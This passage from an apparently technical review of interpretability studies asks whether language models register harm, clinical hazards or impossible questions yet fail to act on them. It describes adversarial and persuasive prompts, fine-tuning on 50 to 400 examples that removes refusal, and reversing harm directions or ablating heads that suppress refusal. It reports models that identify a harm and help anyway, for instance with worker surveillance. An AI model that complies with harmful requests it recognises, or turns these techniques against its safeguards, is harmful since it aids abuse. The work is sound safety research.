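Llama3 behaved similarly, as did Qwen2 with other wordings of the question. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences a judgment about harm and that the refusal direction mainly influences the form of the reply. However, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, whereas they added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. The refusal direction therefore also acted on the tokens just before the answer, where it is easiest to bias a model towards "No".

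The steering results also help classify the failures. In the refusal experiments, the researchers added the difference between the harmful and harmless averages without scaling it, so the added signal had its natural strength. This was usually enough to make Llama3 refuse, so if Llama3 answers a request that carries a harm signal of this size, a routing failure is more likely than a readout failure. This inference is uncertain because the researchers added the vector at every token of the request, and a real request may carry the signal at only a few. The effects were weaker in Llama2 and Qwen2, so either failure is possible in those models.

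A single harmfulness direction also averages over different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each category of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. Reversing the category's own harmfulness direction made the model judge requests in that category harmless in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for reversing the average direction and 32% for reversing the direction for political campaigning. A request that looks harmless along the average direction may therefore still look harmful along a more specific one.

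### Adversarial prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Adversarial prompts are requests altered to get a model to answer them. Zhao and colleagues compared several types by averaging the score *s* over all layers, once at the end of the request and once at the end of the template. Most types usually pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. In those cases the model represented the harm and complied anyway.

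Persuasive prompts could also lower the harmfulness score, sometimes below zero. The activations then resemble those for a harmless request, and the model answers accordingly. In these cases the model fails to recognise the harm, so there is no gap between what it represents and how it acts.

The researchers also created a gap deliberately by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests that they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The requests were the same before and after, so their wording can't explain the change in behaviour. The fine-tuning must have weakened the link between the harm signal and the answer, or added something that outweighs the signal.

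Some of the refusal signal survived the fine-tuning too. The researchers subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the model now answered, this time at the end of the template. Adding the resulting direction to harmless requests still made the model refuse many of them, though slightly fewer as the number of training examples grew.

### Latent Guard

If the harm signal is often still present when refusal fails, it can be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used the score *s* to build a classifier called Latent Guard. It computes *s* at the end of a new request, averages it over the layers and flags the request if the result is positive. The calculation needs no second model and finishes before the reply begins.

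The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They used only requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. The table lists Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second.

| Requests handled wrongly | Llama2 | Llama3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
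| Harmless, but refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Persuasive adversarial prompts, answered | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |

Latent Guard caught at least 91% of the other successful adversarial prompts, except for one type in Qwen2, where it caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

These figures also show roughly how often an attack worked even though the model recognised the request as harmful. Of the persuasive prompts that succeeded against Qwen2, three quarters still left the activations on the harmful side. For Llama2 it was 41.6%, so most of the persuasive prompts that succeeded against it seem to have worked because the model didn't recognise the harm.

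The comparison somewhat favours Latent Guard. The researchers drew some of the examples behind its averages from Sorry-Bench and XSTest, which also supplied the test requests in the first two rows, so the requests may resemble the averages partly because of shared style. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, the Llama3 and Qwen2 versions caught 31.7% and 34.0% of unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama2 version caught 72.7%, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe messages.

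Relevant examples quickly improved performance on unfamiliar material. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the same category, such as 50, raised the range to between 83.3% and 94.7%. Qwen2 may therefore have represented the harms that were originally missed, since better-chosen examples made it possible to detect most of them. These results cover only harmful texts, so they don't measure how many false alarms the extra examples caused.

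### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often many paragraphs long, before it answers, so a signal has more room to change between the request and the reply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal signal token by token through this process.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 256 examples, using the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer. The positive examples were harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that the model refused, and the negative examples were ordinary chat requests with helpful answers from the UltraChat dataset. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples and also did well on harmful requests from another benchmark. They then applied it at every token of the request and the chain of thought, and called its output the refusal score.

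In several models with poor safety records, the score rose during the thinking and levelled off at about the same height as in better-aligned models of the same family. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, where a fixed marker closes the chain of thought. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers, and better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the thinking short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

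The tokens that close the thinking are almost the same for every request, yet the drop occurred on harmful requests and not on harmless ones. The researchers therefore suspected that attention heads were bringing in something from the earlier text. They measured each head's contribution by passing its output alone through the probe:

contribution = *w* · Δ + *b*

Here Δ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the cliff, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly away from refusal. Ablating about 3% of the heads, chosen because they pushed this way, brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score.

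We would expect this pattern from a routing failure, because removing a downstream component restores the refusal. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal whenever another model, LlamaGuard-4, had not classified it as harmful. An answer that the ablation had made incoherent would therefore count as a success. They limited ablation to 3% of heads when measuring written answers because removing more could make the text incoherent. Ablating the same number of random heads would show how much of the improvement depends on which heads are removed.

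### Repairing the cliff with 700 examples

A model that already recognises harmful requests may need only a little training to refuse them. Yin and colleagues tested this with about 40,000 safety examples. For each one, they measured how far the refusal score fell from its plateau to the point just before the answer. They then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest drop, about 1.7% of the total. They call this method Cliff-as-a-Judge. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model, then a 7-billion-parameter model, both of which learned to reason from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

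| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Whole collection | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Selected by a language model | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

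The 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers and reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, less than the whole collection did. But the whole collection produced the safest models.

The result supports the view that these models needed little new knowledge about harm. It is weaker evidence that the cliff is a good way to choose examples, because the comparison did not include 700 randomly chosen examples, which might also have worked well. The training examples and one of the two safety tests also both came from WildJailbreak.

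### Recognition of harm or intention to refuse?

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. The probe's training data can't establish this, because every refused request in it was harmful and every answered request was ordinary chat. The probe could have learned to detect harm, or even a difference in style between the datasets, rather than an intention to refuse. The plateau may show only that the model recognised a harmful request.

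The request is as harmful at the end of the thinking as in the middle, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest why the cliff might still occur. In their chat models, activations at the end of the request tracked whether it was harmful, while activations at the end of the template tracked how the model was about to respond. If reasoning models are similar, Yin and colleagues' probe may respond mainly to harm during the thinking and mainly to refusal just before the answer. The cliff would then reflect a change in what the activations encode, and it could appear even if the model never intended to refuse. The probe's readings during the thinking are also hard to interpret because it was trained only on examples from the last token before the answer.

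Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, used probes that avoid part of this problem. They computed one direction from harmful and harmless requests, and another by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it answered. Because all the requests in the second comparison were harmful, detecting harmfulness isn't enough to tell them apart.

They applied both to Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable in both modes. With thinking off, refused and answered requests also became separable in the later layers, at the end of the request and in the empty space where the thinking would have been. With thinking on, refused and answered requests overlapped throughout the chain of thought.

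This favours the view that the plateau reflects recognition of harm. The comparison isn't direct, because Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in the Qwen3 thinking model they tested. Averaging over the tokens of each chain of thought, as Yan and colleagues did, could also hide a refusal signal that appears at different points in different chains.

The two groups agree that thinking can make refusal less likely. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers to harmful requests, and all four Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with thinking on.

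| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% |

Yan and colleagues found attention heads that appear to support refusal when thinking is off. These heads attend to the empty thinking space, and ablating them lowered the refusal signal more than ablating random heads. They were concentrated in the lower layers, whereas Yin and colleagues' suppressing heads were in deeper ones. A model could contain both. But Yan and colleagues measured the effect with a probe, so it is less certain that these heads change what the model writes.

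Training a model to reason can also weaken refusal. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the share of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on similar text that only required the models to copy information left the rate almost unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on reasoning also made the refusal and compliance signals harder to separate. The average increase in harmful answers was smaller in the four mixture-of-experts models (3.6 points) than in the four ordinary ones (6.5 points), but the largest increase, 14.2 points, was in Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model.

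### When the outcome becomes fixed

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) studied the same question through the text that models generate. They gave 1,946 prompts to four reasoning models and generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

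In all four models, the researchers found that scores varied less among answers that followed the same chain of thought than among all answers to the same prompt. For example, if all the answers after one chain score 0 and all the answers after another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across the prompt but 0 within each chain. If a model decided whether to refuse before it began to think, the choice of chain would make no difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

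They then looked for the point in the chain where the outcome became fixed. For each model, they took 32 prompts where the choice of chain made a large difference, kept the first few sentences of a chain, and had the model write the rest ten times. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged gradually as they kept more sentences. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a refusal cliff, the outcomes often converged after the first sentence. In one example, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had similar effects in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13.

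If the first sentence already makes compliance almost certain, a high refusal score many paragraphs later is unlikely to mean that the model still intends to refuse. The findings are compatible if the opening sentence leads the model to write the text that the suppressing heads respond to at the end, since an outcome can be predictable long before the model computes it. The 32 prompts are also unusual by design. Still, the simplest explanation for both results is that the plateau tracks harm rather than an intention to refuse. Researchers could test this in the distilled models by training a probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, and applying it throughout the thinking.

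Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether one direction controls refusal in reasoning models. Ablating a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models that don't think first. The ablation also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Refusal seems more entangled with other abilities in these models, another reason not to treat the output of one linear probe as a model's intention.

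### Models that identify a harm and help anyway

The gap also appears in what models write. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five open-weight models of 12 to 70 billion parameters on 140 scenarios in seven domains. In one version of each scenario, the model had to identify and analyse a harm. In the other, the user asked for help committing it. A judge model, Gemma 3, rated from 1 to 5 how well the first answer identified the harm and how much harmful guidance the second gave. Bugaud counted a gap when a model scored at least 4 for identification and at least 3 for guidance on the same scenario.

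| Domain | Requests that received harmful help | Harm identified but help given | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% | 1–8% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% | 7–20% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% | 8–21% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 14% | 8–21% |
| Labour | 49.7% | 39% | 29–49% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% | 43–63% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% | 71–87% |

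The share of cases with a gap ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Compliance also varied widely within domains. The models never helped to exploit migrant workers, but they helped with 84.4% of requests for the surveillance of workers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also found that refusal depends on the subject, with models refusing 95% of requests about violent crime and 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal guidance.

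Bugaud's study measures answers, not internal states. The two versions of each scenario were separate conversations, and the first asked the model to identify the harm. A model that can identify a harm when asked may not represent it when someone requests help. Requests in the strictest domains also tended to name the crime, while those about surveillance and scientific fraud more often resembled ordinary technical work. Some of the 79% could therefore be failures of recognition, and only activations recorded during the request for help could show how many.

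No human checked the judge's ratings. In a sample of 140 answers, a second judge model, Llama 3.3, agreed with Gemma 94.9% of the time on whether the model had complied, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

Bugaud repeated the experiment with five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product that adds its own instructions and filters. These models helped with harmful requests much less often (12.6% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7), and again did so most for scientific fraud and surveillance. Opus discussed harms but almost never helped to commit them. This is evidence against a gap between knowledge and action, because a model that recognises a harm and refuses to help is acting on what it recognises. Bugaud instead cites this behaviour as the sharpest case of the gap, and concludes that the gap reappears strongly in these models.

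## Can a model register a medical emergency and still miss it in its answer?

A model should raise an alarm when a patient's message describes an emergency, so a failure here does not involve refusal. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues looked for such failures in Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave the model 400 short cases and asked it to point out any clinical hazard and recommend an action. Physicians had labelled 256 of the cases as benign and 144 as hazards, which ranged from anaphylaxis and overdoses to breaches of privacy.

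Qwen flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%) and 40 of the benign cases. The researchers subtracted this hazard detection rate from their probe's AUROC of 0.982 and reported the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's internal knowledge and its answers. They then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards, with little success.

There is probably a gap in these data, at least for the cases a physician wrote for the study, but its size is much less certain.

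### Comparing the probe and the answers at the same false-alarm rate

The subtraction mixes a sensitivity (the share of hazards flagged) with an AUROC. Flagging cases by coin toss gives an AUROC of 0.5, but the sensitivity can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how the coin is weighted. Qwen had a sensitivity of 45.1% and an 84.4% specificity (the share of benign cases not flagged). To compare the two fairly, one would set the probe's threshold to give the same specificity and then measure its sensitivity.

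The paper does not report that count, but the probe's accuracy puts limits on it. At its best layer, the probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 errors. If all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of 144, or 89.6%. If all 15 were false alarms, its specificity was 241 out of 256, or 94.1%. With any mix of the two, both rates are at least this high, and loosening the threshold can only increase the number of hazards caught. At Qwen's specificity, the gap is therefore between 44.5 and 54.9 points, so the mismatched units matter little.

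### Physician-written cases and real messages

The choice of cases matters more. One physician wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases | Hazards flagged by Qwen | Benign cases flagged by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 | 62 (47%) | 22 (32%) |
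| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 3 (25%) | 18 (10%) |

Nearly all the hazards are physician-written and most of the benign cases are real, so a probe could score well just by recognising the source. To see how well, give every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0, then compare a random hazard with a random benign case, counting a tie as half:

P(higher) = (132/144) × (188/256) = 0.673

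P(tie) = (132/144) × (68/256) + (12/144) × (188/256) = 0.305

AUROC = 0.673 + 0.305/2 = 0.826

A classifier with no medical information would reach about 0.83. It would also do better than Qwen's answers, because flagging 59% of the physician-written cases at random would, on average, produce the same 40 false alarms and catch about 78 hazards, compared with Qwen's 65.

The source of the cases can't explain the whole result, though. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were on the 200 physician-written cases, it would still be right on 185 of them, or 92.5%. Calling every one of those cases a hazard would be right on 66%, and Qwen's answers were right on 54%. The AUROC supports a similar conclusion. The probe put about 680 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case in the wrong order. Even if all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the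 AUROC within that group would be about 0.92. These limits are approximate because the researchers trained and tested the probe with five-fold cross-validation.

By the same arithmetic, the probe's AUROC on the real messages could be as low as 0.70, and its accuracy could be 92.5%, which is worse than calling every message benign (94%). The paper and its appendix report the probe's results only for all 400 cases together, so they give no good evidence of a gap on the kind of message a clinic receives.

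It is also unclear whether the probe, in the physician-written cases, detects a judgment that the patient is in danger or only the presence of words such as "overdose". Its input was the average activation over all the tokens of the prompt. It already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the earliest layer recorded, and the best later layer raised this only to 0.982. At that earliest layer, the model has done little to combine the words, so the average mostly reflects which words are present. A classifier that only counts words might have done nearly as well, but the paper does not include this control.

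### Scoring answers with a list of phrases

Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911", "call your doctor" or "same day". The list fits the task badly. The prompt told Qwen that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so a sensible answer might tell the coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, which matches nothing on the list. The list also omits "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of a recommended action. An answer that said "there is no need to call 911" would count as catching the hazard.

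Many of the hazards don't call for urgent advice. Of the 132 physician-written hazards, 21 concern privacy and 16 concern whether patients follow their prescriptions. A good answer to one of these could easily contain none of the listed phrases.

When the researchers refined the list, Qwen's score rose from 65 hazards to 105 (72.9%). If the refined list only adds phrases, Qwen's specificity can't have gone up, and the matched gap falls to between 17 and 27 points, at most about half the headline figure.

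The original list may well have biased the tests of the interventions, although the researchers argue that it did not because they scored answers with and without an intervention in the same way. By the refined list, about 40 of Qwen's 79 "missed" hazards were not misses, so an intervention could count as correcting one of them just by changing "the patient's provider" to "your doctor".

### Four attempts to correct the misses

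The table counts a hazard as corrected if the model missed it before the intervention and caught it afterwards, and as lost if the reverse happened.

| Intervention | Model | Corrected | Lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
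| "Activation patching", strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| "Activation patching", strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, which means that part of its computation passes through named concepts, in this case 33,732 medical ones. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. For each case, the researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of hazard. Oddly, the best setting they report was switching these concepts off. Raising them to a high but realistic level gave similar results, correcting 19 missed hazards but losing 24 that the model had caught before.

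In the random control, switching off 20 random concepts should have had little effect, because 99.92% of all concept activations were already below 0.01. Yet 55 of the 132 answers changed. Afterwards, Steerling caught 38% of the hazards it had caught before and 31% of those it had missed, so its first answer barely predicted its second. Most likely, the answers vary a great deal from run to run. A second run without any intervention would have measured this variation. The researchers did not train a probe on Steerling, so we don't know whether it represented the hazards it missed.

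The second attempt used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features from a large dictionary, ideally with only a few active at a time. None was available for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the researchers trained their own on the 400 cases. They had 62,662 token activations for a dictionary of 16,384 features, fewer than four per feature. The result was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active at once. Between hazards and benign cases, 3,695 features differed, but given the mix of sources, many of these may only mark the physician's writing.

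The researchers then fixed the top 20 features at their average level in the hazards that Qwen had caught, and in a second test at twice that level. Neither edit changed any result. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but it may never have reached the generated text. Replacing an activation with an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter at least a few answers, and editing random features had no effect either. The experiment lacked a positive control, such as an edit large enough that it must change the answer, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

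The last two attempts use essentially the same method. The "patching" experiment was also steering, because it added a fixed vector at the last token. Both vectors are the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed hazards, scaled to length 1. The experiments differ mainly in the layer, 22 for "patching" and 23 for the "truthfulness separator vector", so it is unsurprising that their results agree.

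At strength 1, the vector did no better than a random one. At strength 5, it gave a net gain of 10 hazards, while a random vector gave a net loss of 6 (3 corrected, 9 lost), which is reasonable evidence that the direction matters. At strength 10, the net gain was 15, but the researchers ran out of computing time for the random control. They tried nothing stronger, so the gain may not have peaked. They also tested the vector on the same hazards they had used to compute it, and according to the refined list, about half of the supposed misses among those hazards were actually catches.

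The paper also does not report how steering affected the benign cases, so the gains could come from a general push towards recommending urgent care. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of decisions about cancer patients, illustrates the risk. The models it tested had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate of these failures because it committed more readily, often to the wrong action.

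These experiments can't settle whether Qwen has a readout failure, because that would require steering at natural strength along the direction that separates hazards from benign cases. The truthfulness vector instead separates caught hazards from missed ones, and its cosine similarity with the hazard direction was only 0.50. The sparse autoencoder experiment targeted features associated with hazards, but it had no positive control, so its null result is weak evidence. The probe also averaged over every token of the prompt, whereas the steering changed only the last token.

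### Errors on medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested many more steering directions and included a positive control. The task was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B. Liu had the model answer each training question ten times and looked for "overthinking", meaning a wrong answer of more than 200 tokens to a question that the model got right at least six times out of ten. Over 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label covers nearly any error on a question that the model usually answers correctly.

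The signal for overthinking is much weaker than the one for clinical hazards. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other error" would score 66.7%. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two kinds of error, was 62.3%, and it recognised only 34% of the overthinking errors. The abstract gives the 71.6% figure as balanced accuracy, but the results section gives it as plain accuracy. Another probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

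These probes read the last token of the finished answer. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is answering, and it may be a result of the mistake rather than earlier information that the model failed to use. In the clinical study, by contrast, the probe worked from the prompt alone.

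Liu steered Llama in 29 ways on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, the layer, the strength and the number of dimensions. None produced a reliable improvement, and several did harm. The table shows some of these results, along with results from two other kinds of edit.

| Edit | Change in accuracy, percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for the detected type of error | −0.2 | 0.95 |
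| Directions of this kind at five layers at once | −1.6 | 0.28 |
| Direction of the 81.5% probe | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| The same probe direction at double strength | −3.8 | 0.01 |
| Shared direction from wrong towards correct answers | −12.1 | below 0.001 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 0.01 |
| Learned non-linear edit | +2.8 | 0.025 |

Steering changed between 38% and 56% of Llama's answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. The first edit in the table corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong. These effects cancelled out because Llama was right about twice as often as it was wrong. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B also made no clear difference.

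Steering may still have a small benefit. For the first edit, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.4. Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be extremely unlikely if steering really added 2.5 points, but the 29 tests are far from independent because they share the same questions and many of the same directions.

As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer towards refusal. On 50 borderline requests, refusals rose from 4 to as many as 9, which confirms that the code can change behaviour. However, the control used later layers and stronger steering. A refusal can also depend on the first few words of a reply, whereas answering an exam question takes a whole chain of reasoning.

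### Entanglement or the wrong edit?

Liu's explanation is that the signal for overthinking is entangled with directions that the model needs for the task, so that any push along it disturbs the reasoning as well. The first piece of evidence is geometric. For each of three types of error, Liu computed a direction *v* from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and averaged the three to get a shared direction. The specificity ratio is the part of *v* that lies outside the shared direction:

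specificity = ‖*v* − proj(*v*)‖² / ‖*v*‖²

Here proj(*v*) is the component of *v* along the shared direction. Overthinking had a ratio of 0.119, so 88% of its squared length lies along the direction it shares with other errors. Shuffling the error types gave an average ratio of 0.370. This is good evidence that overthinking errors resemble other errors inside the model. But the shared direction may not take part in the reasoning, since it could simply reflect whether an answer turned out wrong.

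Liu also compares this ratio with 0.999 for the refusal direction, which can be steered, and suggests that the ratio might predict where steering works. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a ratio of about 0.9998, and nobody would expect steering along it to be useful.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and on a sample of 300 questions it lowered accuracy more than removing any of ten random directions did. As in Frank's study of censorship, though, the random edits probably changed the activations less. A variant that adjusted for the natural spread of the activations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance. Liu also acknowledges that the results fit equally well with the overthinking direction being part of correct reasoning, in which case there aren't two entangled signals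 to separate.

In Liu's last experiment, a small neural network trained on the same kind of labels adjusted each activation at layer 16 according to its current value, instead of adding the same vector every time. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The gain is modest and comes from a single comparison, but if it holds up, editing that layer can improve the answers, even though adding a fixed vector did not. Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 7.4 points without any edit.

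The failed edits therefore rule out large benefits from the specific vectors, layers and strengths tested, but they don't show that the signal can't affect the answer. This caveat applies even more to the clinical study, because it tried far fewer directions and got its best result at the highest strength it tested.

The signal for errors in Llama's answers can also be used without steering. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct and withheld the 40% of answers it rated lowest. Accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. On the full test set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.610, against 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. Asking Llama to state its confidence gave 0.635, although the changed prompt made its answers less accurate. At least some of the information about likely errors can therefore reach the text when Llama is asked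 for its confidence.

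## Does the same gap appear when a model should abstain or choose an action?

A model should abstain when a question has no valid answer. Du and Hu tested whether the internal signal that marks such questions affects what models write. Other researchers have studied models that assess a situation correctly and then choose the wrong action. Some intervened on activations, while others only questioned the models, which gives weaker evidence of a gap between what a model represents and what it does.

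### Recognising impossible questions

Du and Hu used 800 pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs of questions about Python code. Both questions in a pair concern the same kind of operation, but only one has an answer. In each of 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed a single direction from the activations at the end of the question. This direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939 over the 22 combinations of model and subject, and a minimum of 0.841.

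Some kinds of impossible question were much easier to detect than others. Across eight models, the AUROC was at least 0.97 for division by zero and square roots of negative numbers, where a single symbol shows that the question is impossible. It was 0.67 to 0.87 for trigonometric functions at undefined points, and 0.63 to 0.89 for code that calls a method the object doesn't have. Du and Hu introduce the problem with an example from each of these harder categories: the cotangent of −540 degrees and a Python expression that treats a number as text. Some of the wrong answers may therefore occur because the model doesn't recognize that the question is impossible.

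The researchers examined four models' answers to about 50 impossible questions per subject. The models acknowledged the problem in 184 of the 386 usable answers and answered anyway in the other 202. The direction defined by this difference in behaviour had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction in the six combinations with more carefully checked labels.

A positive cosine here means that the questions a model acknowledged as impossible lie further along the impossibility direction, on average, than the ones it answered anyway, so the signal tended to be weaker when the model failed. The true cosine may be higher than 0.40, because random error in a direction estimated from 50 questions tends to lower its cosine with other directions. To measure the gap, researchers could apply the impossibility direction only to the questions the models answered anyway, as Zhao and colleagues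 did with harmful requests.

### The cost of the projection step

Du and Hu did not compute the impossibility direction from the raw activations. They first found the 100 perpendicular directions along which the answerable questions varied most, and removed them from every activation:

*h*′ = *h* − Σᵢ (*h* · *v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ, for *i* = 1, …, 100

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction to be removed, scaled to length 1. The impossibility direction is the average *h*′ for impossible questions minus the average *h*′ for answerable ones, also scaled to length 1. Du and Hu argue that the removed directions mostly carry topic and phrasing, which make the signal harder to see.

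Detection improves only modestly, since the average AUROC is already 0.907 without this step. In three of the four combinations tested, a more flexible linear classifier did at least as well on the raw activations.

The projection has a much larger effect on the geometry. The average cosine with the safety-refusal direction is 0.087 with the projection and 0.240 without it. The highest value without it is 0.781, for Gemma-3-4B on code.

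The full cosine is the sum of a part from the 100 removed directions and a part from everything else. For Gemma-3-4B on code, the sum is:

0.781 = 0.768 + 0.013

Across all 22 combinations, the removed directions account for 81% of the cosine on average. Du and Hu conclude that most of the overlap comes from topic and phrasing rather than impossibility. That may be right, but the model doesn't remove these directions, so its later layers receive the full activations. In those activations, the safety-refusal direction separates impossible maths questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.834. The refusal mechanism may therefore still receive information about impossibility, despite the low cosine.

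Safety refusal may also be the wrong comparison. Du and Hu found essentially no "I cannot answer" replies to impossible questions. When the models noticed the problem, they said that a value was undefined or that the code would raise an error. These are ordinary informative answers, and there is no obvious reason for them to depend on the mechanism behind refusals of harmful requests.

### Steering towards and away from abstention

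Du and Hu then steered four models along the impossibility direction. They added the direction while the model answered valid questions, to see whether it would start calling them invalid. They also subtracted it on questions that the model had acknowledged were impossible, to see whether it would start answering them. They tried four strengths, from 5 to 40 times the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. The table shows the share of answers that changed as expected, in percentage points above the share for a random direction.

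| Model and subject | Added to valid questions: weakest push | Added: best push | Subtracted from impossible questions: weakest push | Subtracted: best push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, maths | −2.0 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 2.1 | 35.4 | 7.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 2.1 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, code | 2.1 | 35.4 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, maths | 0.0 | 7.0 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
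| Qwen3-14B, code | 4.3 | 37.0 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 2.2 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 0.0 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

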